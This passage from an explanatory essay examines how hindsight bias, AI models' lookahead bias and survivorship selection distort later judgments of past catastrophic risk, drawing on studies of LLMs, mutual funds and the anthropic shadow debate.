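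This is only partly encouraging for a retrospective panel. There are no precedents for judging the risk of human extinction in a given year, and a panel asked for a probability would give the kind of answer that hindsight distorted. Judges might do better at a narrower question, such as whether a company followed the safety rules in force at the time.

### Averaging and discussion

Panels usually report an average or median, on the theory that individual errors cancel out. But averaging does not remove an error that everyone shares. Suppose that the right answer is 40%, and that knowing the outcome lowers every member's estimate by 8 points. Their estimates also vary for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The typical error of an average of *n* independent estimates is then

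√(8² + 20²/*n*).

This is about 21.5 points for one person, 8.9 for 25 people and 8.1 for 400, and no panel of any size could get it below 8. A large panel may look more trustworthy than it is, because the members' close agreement about the average doesn't measure their shared bias.

Group discussion could reduce members' shared hindsight bias if one of them remembers facts that the others have forgotten. In 1995, Kamin and Rachlinski wrote that the effect of group deliberation on hindsight bias was unknown. Later evidence suggests that the effect varies. Oeberst and colleagues cite a 2010 comparison of groups and individuals by Choi and Choi, in which the results depended on how plausible the outcome was.

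Research on appeal courts shows that one member can influence the rest of a panel. In a study that Rachlinski and Wistrich describe, plaintiffs alleging sex discrimination won more often before three-judge panels with one woman than before panels of three men, even though the two men could outvote her. Someone who took the danger seriously at the time might similarly change how a panel judges a past risk, and so might a confident colleague who claims to have known all along that everything would be fine.

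### Accounts written after the event

By 2100, few panelists will remember the 2020s. Most will rely on histories, official reports and encyclopedias written by people who knew how things had turned out. The panel could therefore absorb hindsight bias from its sources, in addition to any of its own.

Wikipedia keeps every old version of each article, so researchers can look for hindsight bias by comparing versions from before and after an event. Oeberst and colleagues did this for a state election, and also surveyed people before and after the result. Other participants rated how strongly the old and new versions of the article suggested a particular outcome, and how foreseeable and inevitable they made it seem. The people surveyed showed hindsight bias but the article did not, and a statistical test gave substantial support for the absence of bias in the article, rather than merely failing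 to detect it.

Earlier research had found hindsight bias in Wikipedia's articles about disasters but not in its articles about other kinds of event. Meuer, Nestler and Oeberst (2022), in *What determines hindsight bias in written work?*, found the problem to be more general. They examined 40 real articles about various events and again found the bias. In three preregistered experiments with 720 people in total, participants then wrote or edited articles themselves, and each experiment varied one possible influence:

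- **The need for an explanation.** The amount of bias depended on how strongly the event made people want to make sense of it.
- **Causal information.** The amount of bias also depended on whether writers had verifiable information about what had caused the event.
- **Content policies.** Giving writers a policy on what an article should contain had no detectable effect.

The failure of Wikipedia's content policies makes it harder to credit editorial rules for its good performance on the election. A simpler explanation is that an ordinary election needs less explaining than a disaster. Meuer and colleagues suggest that disaster coverage, research reports and written expert opinions might be especially prone to hindsight bias. A retrospective panel would read all of these, and its own report would be an expert opinion.

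In earlier experiments by some of the same researchers, reading biased articles created hindsight bias in people who had not heard of the event and increased it in people who knew about the event and were already biased.

It is unclear how well these findings apply to catastrophes that did not happen. Few people ask why a quiet decade was quiet, so there may be few biased accounts of it. People do try to explain famous near misses. Histories that explain why deterrence worked in 1962 could make peace look inevitable, while histories that focus on the submarine B-59 could make war look closer than it was. Using old versions of articles partly avoids this problem, because a panel can read what people wrote before they knew the outcome.

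### AI models that have already read the ending

The Manifold question about 2023 allows superintelligences on its panel, so their hindsight matters too. Nobody can test superintelligences yet, but researchers have tested today's large language models, which learn by predicting text. Their training data usually stop at a cutoff date. A model may have learned the outcome of an event that happened before that date, even if the user does not mention it.

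Researchers call the resulting problem *leakage* or *lookahead bias*. Leakage occurs when knowledge of the outcome enters a judgment that was supposed to be made without it. Hindsight bias is the distortion of judgments made with that knowledge. Leakage can conceal hindsight bias in an experiment. If a model already knows that the missile crisis ended peacefully, telling it so may not change its answer, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that knowing the outcome has no effect on the model's judgment.

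Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test for leakage. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B only a company's name and a date, and asked whether its shares rose or fell that day. On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. The model put the probability of a rise that day at about 99.99%, although the question contained no news. Its average tendency to answer rather than reply "unknown" was substantial for years before its training cutoff in December 2023 and fell almost to zero for later dates.

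Gao and colleagues then had the model predict share prices from news headlines. Its predictions were more informative for the companies and dates it seemed to have memorized. A one-standard-deviation increase in this measure of memorization strengthened the link between predictions and actual returns by 0.067 percentage points, about a third of the model's ordinary effect. Memorization made no detectable difference for 2024, which was after the cutoff.

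A model that seems to forecast a past event well may therefore be recalling it. Masking names and dates helps only partly. Gao and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) in which neither masking nor telling models to respect the historical cutoff stopped them from recalling old economic figures.

### Do the models show hindsight bias?

Early research on hindsight bias in AI models tested something closer to outcome bias. In the 2022 "hindsight neglect" task, models had to decide whether a bet had been worth taking given its odds. Larger models did worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 solved the task in 2023.

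*Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) describes two later studies that found language models sensitive to hindsight. Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated an experiment on judgments of legal responsibility and found that knowing the outcome affected the models much more than people. When Matsuura and colleagues (2026) showed models complete clinical timelines, including what later happened to the patient, the models' judgments shifted in the way hindsight bias predicts. Some of that shift may be legitimate, because later data, such as a second X-ray of a tumour, can show what was wrong with the patient all along.

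A larger experiment found the reverse of hindsight bias. Jhang (2026), in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible results. Models estimated the probability of a result either without being told what happened, or after being told that the result had occurred and instructed to ignore this. On average, they gave a result a lower probability when told it had occurred. The difference was at least 1.2 points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, it was at least 0.3 points at low reasoning effort and 2.4 at high effort.

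The models may have tried to correct for hindsight and gone slightly too far, but Jhang could not establish the cause. Without the instruction to set the result aside, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave answers 3.9 points higher, and Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort 0.9 points higher. If models overcorrected in the same way when judging a danger that humanity had survived, they would slightly overstate it. But the effects are small, and predicting an everyday mishap is very different from judging the chance of a nuclear war.

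Jhang's main question was whether averaging five weighted estimates from a model helps, since averaging several guesses from the same person can improve accuracy. The results were inconsistent. With Gemini 3.8 Flash at high effort, averaging moved answers 4.5 points towards the known result, which might have cancelled the overcorrection or replaced it with ordinary hindsight bias.

In another test, the models were told that a result had occurred and then estimated its probability, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates instead of one increased gpt-oss-120b's shortfall from 100% by 10.7 points and reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's by 4.2 points. Arithmetic may explain part of the failure. No estimate can exceed 100%, so five estimates that differ at all must average less than that. Similarly, when a model's estimate of a risk is close to zero, more varied estimates can only raise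 the average, which makes the method a poor choice for very small risks of catastrophe.

### Lessons from lucky results

AI systems can also carry outcome bias from one task to the next. Some AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps, write themselves lessons after each task and read them before the next. Nakayashiki tested whether a chance result shapes the advice in these lessons. In each of 256 simulated tasks, an agent could use either of two tools. A log showed that the better tool had worked 80% to 93% of the time over at least 180 runs, and the worse one 50% to 70%. A model read about one more run, whose result he had assigned, and wrote a lesson. A fresh session of the same model then read the log, the result and the lesson, and chose a tool.

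The better tool was always the right choice, because one more result could not outweigh such a long record. The table shows how often the 11 models chose the worse tool after the better one had failed by chance.

| Saved note that the model read | Share choosing the worse tool |
|---|---|
| An irrelevant fact | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after a success | 0.4% |
| A lesson written after the chance failure | 11.6% |
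| The same, but the writer had to judge the decision by what was known beforehand | 7.5% |
| The same, but one instruction covered both results and let the writer say that nothing needed to change | 3.1% |

The lesson contained no new evidence, so its effect resembles that of the favorable review that misled the newcomer in the example about releasing an AI system. Writing the lesson made one piece of bad luck look like a reason. The effect was about 18 points when the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and 4 points when the log described them as independent. Without that information, a recent failure could reasonably suggest that the tool had developed a fault, so some of the larger effect may not be an error.

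Lessons from bad luck clearly affected six models, by up to 35 points: Grok 4.7, Kimi K3, Mistral Large 4, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. The effect was below 10 points for three Claude 5.5 models, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

Surviving a catastrophe is more like a lucky success, in which the worse tool happens to work. Nakayashiki found almost no effect in this case (0.2 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 0.5), which suggests that models don't readily conclude from one lucky result that a poor decision was a good one. But the models had a log of hundreds of runs showing that the tool was poor. No comparable log exists for civilizations that built advanced AI, so it would be much harder to check whether a decision that seemed to work was a good one.

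### Asking a copy that does not know

AI models can come close to consulting a version of themselves that never learned the outcome, which people cannot do. Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, studied this with GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B, both of which newer models have since overtaken. Their experiments concerned race, gender and users' opinions rather than known outcomes, but the models similarly had to answer as if they did not know something.

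The models made yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Christian and Mazor compared each answer with the one the same model gave when the description did not mention race or gender. They measured the difference in log-odds, where a difference of 1 multiplies or divides the odds of a "yes" by about 2.7.

| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
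| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Remove them from the text, then judge only that text | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the answers further from those of models that did not know the outcome, and asking a model to imagine not knowing moved them furthest. The instructions did reduce some of the average differences between groups. A panel should therefore not assume that an AI model can report what it would have thought without knowing an outcome, even if its answers look unbiased on average.

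Christian and Mazor then let the models send questions to a fresh copy of themselves. A copy that never sees a person's race cannot be influenced by it, and models given the blind copy's answer mostly adopted it. But when GPT-4.1 was told to ignore race and gender, a third of its questions to the copy still contained pronouns that revealed the person's gender, although it never stated either directly. Removing every clue to the outcome from a file on an old crisis would be harder, since the mere existence of a survivor's memoir shows that its author lived.

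A fresh copy also has the same training data as the original. That data might not reveal the outcome of an invented case or a very recent event, but it would still show that the missile crisis ended without a nuclear war. To avoid this, a model would have to be trained only on text written before the outcome. Gao and colleagues cite a 2026 model by Kelly and colleagues that was built this way. It has 4 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion words or word fragments of text sorted by date. Llama-3.3-70B has 70 billion parameters, so the smaller model may reason less well about the evidence. A future panel could train a stronger one on text from before 2024 and ask it how great the risk from AI looked, if enough accurately dated text survives.

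## How survival selects the verdicts

Suppose a later panel had no hindsight bias and worked out the exact chance of catastrophe that its own world had faced. Only surviving worlds can produce such verdicts, and dangerous worlds survive less often than safe ones. Even if each verdict were right for its own world, the average verdict would therefore be lower than the average chance across all the worlds that had seemed possible beforehand.

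### Funds that closed

Investment funds show the same selection. Companies close funds that do badly or merge them into others, and many databases list only the funds that still trade. Carhart, Carpenter and colleagues (2002), in *Mutual Fund Survivorship*, avoided this omission by collecting data on all known diversified US equity funds from 1962 to 1995, including those that had disappeared. They measured each fund's *alpha*, its return beyond what its mix of investments would normally earn.

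| Funds | Number | Average alpha per month |
|---|---|---|
| Still operating at the end of 1995 | 1,346 | −0.03% |
| Gone by then | 725 | −0.34% |
| All | 2,071 | −0.14% |

The average fund fell short of its benchmark by 0.14% a month, but someone who saw only the surviving funds would conclude that it had almost matched the benchmark. The difference of 0.11 percentage points a month is about 1.3 points a year.

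Estimates of the bias vary with the data and the method. Carhart and colleagues put it at about 1% a year for samples longer than 15 years. Carhart's 1997 draft of *Mutual Fund Survivorship* lists other researchers' estimates, which run from 0.2% to 1.4%. The fund company Dimensional found in *Why Worry About Survivorship Bias?* that leaving out closed funds raised the median alpha of US equity funds by 0.60 percentage points a year from 1991 to 2020.

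Carhart and colleagues found a bias of only 0.07% in one-year samples. They explain why the bias grows in longer samples with a model in which companies close a fund after several poor years instead of one. A surviving fund's latest return has then counted towards only one decision about whether to close it, while most of its earlier returns have counted towards several, so a longer record has been filtered more thoroughly. All the managers in this model are equally good, so the surviving funds have better records only because they were lucky.

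Like surviving funds, surviving worlds have lucky records, since none of them contains an extinction. They may also have been less dangerous to begin with than worlds that did not survive, just as surviving funds may have had better managers. This second difference would affect even a panel that could measure the danger directly instead of relying on the record.

Researchers can correct for missing funds by starting from a complete list. In *U.S. Persistence Scorecard Year-End 2025*, Ganti, Di Gioia and colleagues ranked US equity funds by their performance over the five years to December 2020, then tracked them all. By December 2025, fund companies had merged or liquidated 23% of the funds from the bottom quarter and 10% of those from the top quarter. Nobody has a list of worlds that includes the ones that ended, so researchers have to calculate the size of the survivorship effect without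 one.

### The average chance in surviving worlds

Let *p* be the chance of the catastrophe. People do not know *p* beforehand, so they consider a range of possible worlds, each with its own value of *p*, and give more weight to the more plausible ones. Let *m* be the weighted average of *p*, and *v* its variance, the average squared distance from *m*. The average among surviving worlds follows in three lines:

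1. A world survives with probability 1 − *p*, so the share of worlds that survive is 1 − *m*.
2. Weighting each *p* by its world's probability of surviving gives an average of (*m* − average of *p*²) ÷ (1 − *m*).
3. The average of *p*² is *m*² + *v*, so the average among surviving worlds is (*m* − *m*² − *v*) ÷ (1 − *m*), which simplifies to

***m* − *v*/(1 − *m*).**

The first term, *m*, is the average danger before anyone knows which worlds survive. The variance *v* measures how much the worlds differ in danger. If they are all equally dangerous, the average among survivors is still *m*. The divisor 1 − *m* is the share of worlds that survive. For a given variance, the average falls further when fewer worlds survive.

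Suppose *p* seems equally likely to be 5% or 50%. Then *m* is 27.5%. Each value lies 0.225 from that average, so *v* is 0.225², or about 0.051. Dividing *v* by 1 − *m*, which is 0.725, gives a fall of about 7 percentage points, to 20.5%.

Suppose there are 1,000 worlds with a 5% chance of catastrophe and 1,000 with a 50% chance. On average, 950 of the first group and 500 of the second survive. The safer worlds were half of the original total, but they make up 950 of the 1,450 survivors, or about 66%.

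| Possible values of *p*, equally likely | Average beforehand | Average among surviving worlds |
|---|---|---|
| 27.5% only | 27.5% | 27.5% |
| 5% or 50% | 27.5% | 20.5% |
| 1% or 90% | 45.5% | 9.2% |
| 1% or 3% | 2% | 1.99% |

In the third row, the average falls by almost four-fifths because only 100 of every 1,000 worlds with a 90% chance of catastrophe survive, compared with 990 of every 1,000 with a 1% chance. The average risk in this row was higher than in the second row beforehand, but is much lower afterwards. In the last row, the average hardly changes because nearly all the worlds survive, even though one possible value is three times the other. Selection matters a lot only if people had reason to take a high chance of catastrophe seriously.

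The formula also works for the box with one fair die and one loaded one. The chance of a six was either 1/6 or 1/2, with an average of 1/3 and a variance of 1/36. Among players who did not throw a six, the average chance falls by 1/24, to about 29%.

Biologists use a more general version of this calculation. According to *Natural selection. VI. Partitioning the information in fitness and characters* (2013), selection changes a trait's average by the covariance between the trait and fitness, divided by average fitness. Covariance measures how much two quantities vary together. If the trait is a world's chance of catastrophe, *p*, and the world's fitness is its probability of surviving, 1 − *p*, the covariance is −*v* and average fitness is 1 − *m*. The change is therefore −*v*/(1 − *m*), as before.

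### Surviving one decade after another

Some dangers last for many decades, and catastrophe eliminates more of the dangerous worlds each decade. Suppose the chance of catastrophe stays fixed at 5% per decade in half of the possible worlds and 50% per decade in the other half.

| Decades survived | Average chance per decade among surviving worlds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 27.5% |
| 1 | 20.5% |
| 2 | 14.8% |
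| 3 | 10.7% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 5.1% |

After a century, almost all the surviving worlds are of the safer kind, so the average risk among survivors has fallen by more than four-fifths even though no individual world has become safer.

Lenders see this happen with mortgages. When interest rates fall, the borrowers most inclined to refinance pay off their loans first, and the rate of early repayment among the rest declines. Lesniewski (2026), in *Mortgage Burnout and Selection Effects in Heterogeneous Cox Hazard Models*, shows that this requires no change in any borrower's behaviour. His equation has two parts:

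change in the average rate = average change in individual rates − variance of individual rates.

The equation describes change from moment to moment. It has no divisor like 1 − *m* because almost every loan survives any single moment.

Under the equation, the danger of catastrophe can also grow unnoticed. If the chance of catastrophe rises in every world, but its variance across worlds is as large as the average rise, the average chance among surviving worlds stays level.

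Survival figures alone cannot show whether individuals become safer with age or whether those at higher risk tend to die first. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) models the fall in death rates early in life by giving a number of imaginary clocks to each individual, who dies when the first one rings. The clocks ring at a constant rate, but individuals with more clocks tend to die sooner. The survivors therefore have fewer clocks on average, and the population's death rate falls. The paper points out that a population in which each individual becomes safer with age could produce exactly the same survival figures.

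### When a catastrophe leaves someone to judge it

A catastrophe might kill most people and still leave enough of them to hold an inquiry. Let *s* be the probability that a panel exists after a catastrophe. A world then has a panel with probability 1 − *p* + *sp*, which equals 1 − (1 − *s*)*p*. Using this in place of 1 − *p* in the derivation gives an average chance, among all worlds with a panel, of

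***m* − (1 − *s*)*v*/(1 − (1 − *s*)*m*).**

If *s* is zero, this is the original formula. If *s* is one, a panel always exists and the average stays at *m*.

| Probability *s* that a panel exists after a catastrophe | Average if *p* is 5% or 50% | Average if *p* is 1% or 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.5% | 9.2% |
| 0.1 | 21.4% | 15.3% |
| 0.5 | 24.6% | 32.7% |
| 0.9 | 27.0% | 43.4% |
| 1 | 27.5% | 45.5% |

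These averages include panels that meet after a catastrophe. If *p* is 5% or 50%, accurate panels report an average of 45.9% after a catastrophe and 20.5% without one, whatever the value of *s*. The original formula therefore applies to someone who already knows that the catastrophe did not happen.

A simulation in the LessWrong post *"We've been fine before, so we'll be fine again" is a fallacy* also covers disasters that leave survivors, but it measures a different bias, the error an average observer would make by estimating risk from a count of past disasters in their own world. It follows 100,000 worlds through disasters that kill anywhere from 2% of the population to all of it. Each type has a 1% chance of striking each year. When disasters had no lasting effects, observers underestimated the chance of survivable ones only slightly. When severe disasters also slowed later growth, observers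 put the chance of the worst survivable ones at about half its true value.

The chance of each disaster was the same in every simulated world, so *v* was zero and a panel that knew the chance would have reported it correctly. The observers misjudged the chance because they relied on records, which contain fewer disasters in the worlds where most people live. The post's author uses the model to show that the effect can arise, not to measure its real size.

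### Which past risk the panel reports

The selection formula applies directly to a panel that reports the *chance*. If *p* was equally likely to be 5% or 50%, about 66% of surviving panels will report 5% and the rest will report 50%. Their average is 20.5%, although every panel is correct.

This can mislead someone who wants to know the risk in advance and treats a forecast of the panel's verdict as an estimate of that risk. If the panel meets, the best forecast of its average verdict is 20.5%, but the best estimate of the danger is still 27.5%. The average verdict alone is not enough to calculate the gap, because 20.5% would also be the correct average if the chance had been exactly 20.5% in every world, and then no correction would be needed.

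A forecaster who can predict how often panels would give each verdict can undo the selection by dividing each verdict's share of panels by the probability of survival it implies. In the example, 65.5% ÷ 0.95 and 34.5% ÷ 0.50 both come to about 69%, so the two kinds of world were equally common at first and the average risk before selection was 27.5%. The method is unreliable for extreme dangers. Only one in 100 worlds with a 99% chance of catastrophe leaves a panel, so the forecaster divides by 0.01, which multiplies any error in the predicted share of such panels by 100. The method can't be used to estimate how many worlds were certain to end, because those worlds leave no panels.

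The Manifold question that asks experts in 2100 for a Beta distribution tries to correct for selection by subtracting one from alpha. This correction is exact in some cases. With an alpha of 8 and a beta of 1, the average chance of catastrophe is 11.1%, and the formula gives 10% among surviving worlds. An alpha of 9 and a beta of 1 also give an average of 10%, so subtracting one from the experts' alpha recovers the original distribution.

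But the correction fails if the experts have discovered the actual chance of survival. If they knew it had been exactly 95%, they would report very large parameters, such as 95,000 and 5,000, and subtracting one would change almost nothing. Their verdict would be accurate, but the average verdict across surviving worlds would still underestimate the original danger.

A panel that reports the *warranted probability* need not give lower answers. In the 5% or 50% example, the evidence available beforehand supported 27.5% whatever happened afterwards, just as the player's evidence about the two dice supported 1/3 whichever die she had drawn. Every accurate panel will therefore report 27.5%. The other question, Manifold's *If humanity survives to 2100, what will experts believe*, is about the warranted probability, so this kind of selection should not affect accurate answers to it.

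The result changes if the evidence has not yet arrived. Suppose a warning sign appears in seven-ninths of the worlds with a 50% chance of catastrophe and two-ninths of those with a 5% chance. The warranted probability is then 40% in worlds where the sign appears and 15% in the rest. Worlds with the sign survive less often, so the average warranted probability among surviving worlds is 25.3%, slightly below the 27.5% average across all worlds. The same formula gives this figure if *v* is the variance of the warranted probability instead of the chance. Evidence seldom reveals the chance completely, so the warranted probability usually varies less than the chance, and its average among surviving worlds falls less.

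A commenter on the question about 2023 considers the extreme case in which advanced AI always brings doom, so only worlds that never built it hold the poll. The chance of doom that accurate panels would report then depends on what was already settled in 2023. If it was already settled whether anyone would build advanced AI, the chance was either 0% or 100%, and every surviving panel would report 0%. If that was still open, with even odds, the chance was 50% in every world, and every surviving panel would report 50%. Panelists could therefore agree on all the events since 2023 and still give either answer.

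### Selection compared with hindsight bias

An ideal learner who starts out thinking that the chance of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5% or 50% would estimate it at 27.5%. If she survives, she would lower her estimate to 20.5%. This assumes that people may treat their own survival as evidence, as Thomas (2024) argues in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. The calculation doesn't show how much further hindsight bias would lower her estimate.

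In Fischhoff's first experiment, telling students how an event ended multiplied the odds they gave that ending by 1.96 on average. Applying that factor to survival gives a rough comparison. If the chance of catastrophe is 27.5%, the odds of survival are 0.725/0.275, or about 2.6. Multiplying by 1.96 raises them to about 5.2, which leaves a 16% chance of catastrophe. The ideal learner multiplies the odds by only about 1.5.

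The 16% is only an illustration. The factor comes from outcomes that had seemed much less likely beforehand than survival does in this example, and hindsight bias seems to be weaker for non-events.

| Possible values of *p*, equally likely | Average beforehand | Ideal learner after surviving | Laboratory factor applied to survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.5% only | 27.5% | 27.5% | 16% |
| 5% or 50% | 27.5% | 20.5% | 16% |
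| 1% or 90% | 45.5% | 9.2% | 30% |

The laboratory factor is the same however uncertain people were beforehand, while the ideal shift depends entirely on that uncertainty. In the first row, the whole fall of 11 points is an error. In the second, 7 points are justified and about 4 are not. In the third, someone who shifted by the laboratory factor would have learned far too little from surviving. The size of the drop in estimated risk is therefore not enough to show whether people judged well or were biased by hindsight.

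Hindsight bias can add to the effect of selection. Suppose each panel learns the true chance in its world, but hindsight distorts its verdict by the laboratory factor. Panels that should report 5% would report about 2.6%, and those that should report 50% would report about 34%. The average verdict across the surviving worlds would be about 13%, less than half of the original 27.5%. Training the panelists to avoid hindsight bias could raise that average to at most 20.5%.

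## Whether survival misleads the survivors

The panels in these calculations knew the true chance of catastrophe in their own world. A real panel would have to estimate it partly from historical records, which cannot include any catastrophe that would have left no observers. Researchers call these unobservable catastrophes the *anthropic shadow* and disagree about whether survivors need to correct for it.

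### Records without the fatal cases

In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that people who estimate dangers such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes from how often they happened in the past will systematically underestimate the ones that could have wiped them out. Their argument rests on a simple model that Ćirković had already set out in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007).

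In the model, a catastrophe strikes during some past period with probability *P*, and observers survive it with probability *Q*. A world can therefore have observers at the end of the period in two ways. Either no catastrophe struck, which has probability 1 − *P*, or one struck and they survived, which has probability *PQ*. The share of surviving worlds with a catastrophe in their records is

***PQ* ÷ (1 − *P* + *PQ*).**

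Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting and observers have a 10% chance of surviving an eruption. Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no eruption, and observers survive in 50 of the other 500. Only 50 of the 550 worlds with surviving observers, about 9%, have an eruption on record, so the true chance is 5.5 times the rate among those worlds.

| Chance of surviving an eruption (*Q*) | Share of surviving worlds with an eruption on record, if *P* is 50% | True chance divided by that share |
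|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 1 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9.1% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1.0% | 50.5 |
| 0% | 0% | No finite number |

The deadlier a kind of event is, the less often survivors find one in their past. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for events that would certainly kill everyone.

Observers may also owe their existence to some catastrophes. About 65 million years ago, an asteroid impact caused a mass extinction that influenced which animals evolved afterwards. Ćirković argues that humans would not exist today if the impact had been much smaller or larger. Any observers whose existence depended on such a catastrophe would find one in their past, even if most planets seldom had one.

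### Looking for evidence outside the shadow

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argued in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that life's survival on Earth for nearly four billion years does not show that events capable of destroying it are extremely rare. In their view, a typical region of space might be sterilized every 10,000 years, and Earth might have been very lucky.

They therefore looked for evidence that did not depend on Earth's survival. One source is the other planets in the solar system, none of which has turned into a black hole. But this evidence cannot rule out vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. It would spread at the speed of light, so nobody could see it happen elsewhere before it reached them.

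Tegmark and Bostrom used the date of Earth's formation, 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, to estimate how rare vacuum decay is. If such catastrophes struck each region once every billion years on average, a planet that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang would be about 60 times as likely as Earth to last long enough to have observers. Most observers would then live on planets that formed early. Earth's late formation is therefore evidence that the catastrophes are rare. Tegmark and Bostrom calculated with 95% confidence that the average interval between them is more than 2.5 billion years, and with 99.9% confidence that it is more than 1.1 billion.

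In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) started instead from humanity's own survival, then tested how far the anthropic shadow could distort the result. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk of extinction from natural causes had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about one in a million. With an annual risk of 1 in 87,000, it would have been about 10%. The genus *Homo* has existed for about two million years, and an annual risk of 1 in 870,000 would have given it the same 10% chance of lasting that long.

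Humans could not study their own record until they had developed language and science, which might have required a long period of good luck. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled this in several ways. If the ability to study the record arises through a single chance step, the shadow changes their limits by at most a factor of about two. In a very dangerous world, most species would die out before taking that step, and the few that took it would usually have done so early, so their scientists would find a record much shorter than humanity's 200,000 years.

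The shadow could matter much more if science always took a fixed 200,000 years to develop. Every species with scientists would then have a survival record at least that long, however dangerous its world was. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider a fixed time implausible. If the annual risk were 1 in 10,000, they put the chance of surviving 200,000 years at 1 in 200 million, though their formula gives about 1 in 500 million. It would be strange to accept that much luck in surviving while ruling out any luck in developing science early. Another reason to doubt a fixed time is that people in parts of Africa were making art and advanced tools as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia.

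Other species provide a further check, because humans could have existed to study the record even if those species had died out. Most great apes show no sign of a population collapse around the time Toba erupted in Sumatra 74,000 years ago. Some researchers have suggested that this eruption nearly killed off humanity, but the great ape evidence makes it less likely that humans survived only by extraordinary luck.

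### A coin, a dog and a Martian

Thomas argues that survivors do not need to correct for the anthropic shadow. He imagines Jack, who belongs to a late generation on a planet with supervolcanoes. An eruption has an unknown chance *P* of occurring before each generation, and life has a known chance *Q* of surviving each eruption. Jack finds that eruptions preceded a certain fraction of past generations. Thomas thinks that if the record is long enough, Jack should be confident that *P* is close to that fraction. He defends this by starting with an ordinary coin and changing one thing at a time.

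Jacob flips a coin many times to find out whether it is biased. If it lands heads 40% of the time, he should become confident that the chance of heads is close to 40%.

Now suppose Jacob has a dog, Gemma, who sometimes barks when she sees heads. Jacob knows how likely each head is to make her bark, and she stays silent throughout. If he had not been counting, her silence would suggest few heads. But he knows how many heads there were, and once that number is fixed, the coin's bias doesn't affect whether she barks, so he can ignore her silence.

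In the next case, Jill lives on Mars, where people face no risk of extinction. She lives at the same time as Jack, studies Earth's history and finds the same eruptions as he does, none of them fatal. A fatal eruption is like a bark from Gemma. Jill should therefore estimate *P* from the frequency of eruptions, just as Jacob estimates his coin's bias from the frequency of heads. The anthropic shadow cannot affect her, because she would have existed even if life on Earth had ended.

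Jack and Jill can share almost all their evidence. Both can know Earth's whole history, and that Jack lives on Earth and Jill on Mars. Jack also knows that he is Jack, but this has no apparent bearing on how often volcanoes erupt. So if Jill can trust the record, Jack can too. Unlike Jack, Jill could have discovered that life on Earth had ended, but according to Thomas, people should form beliefs from the evidence they have, regardless of what other evidence they could have had.

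The mathematics is short. If there were *k* eruptions before *n* generations and life survived them all, the probability of that record is

(number of possible orders) × *P*ᵏ × (1 − *P*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ × *Q*ᵏ.

The last factor, *Q*ᵏ, is the probability of surviving all *k* eruptions. It is the same for every value of *P*, so it cancels when Jack compares those values. The remaining factors give the probability of *k* heads in *n* flips of a coin.

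Thomas argues that Earth's long survival is evidence about past risk, and he also explains why the opposite view is tempting. Suppose David looks for ten 100-year-olds who eat a Mediterranean diet. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but he learns nothing about the diet from this, because he recruited only people who were still alive. If he had chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all had lived to 100, their survival would be good evidence for the diet. People who worry about the shadow treat Earth like the first group, but Thomas argues that its survival is evidence in the same way as the second group's.

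### How the two effects cancel

The calculations by Thomas and by Ćirković and colleagues are both correct, although Thomas's conclusion may seem to contradict the Ćirković model, in which survivors find too few eruptions. Suppose Jack thinks *P* is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/11, and knows that life survives one eruption in ten. He belongs to the 11th generation and finds one eruption on record.

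| Evidence | Probability if *P* is 1/2 | Probability if *P* is 1/11 | Which value it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived to the 11th generation | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by 281 to 1 |
| There was exactly one eruption, given that life survived | 38.6% | 9.9% | 1/2, by 3.9 to 1 |
| Both | 0.054% | 3.9% | 1/11, by 72 to 1 |

Jack's evidence as a whole strongly favours a true chance of 1/11, the frequency in the record. The middle row, which contains the anthropic shadow, would by itself lead him to conclude that the chance was probably 1/2, or 5.5 times that frequency, because one eruption in 11 generations is a typical record among surviving worlds with that chance. But worlds with so high a chance of eruption seldom survive that long, and the top row accounts for this.

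Thomas describes the mistake of using only the middle row as a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes a similar mistake if she declares a patient healthy because of a negative test, without asking how likely the patient was to have the disease beforehand.

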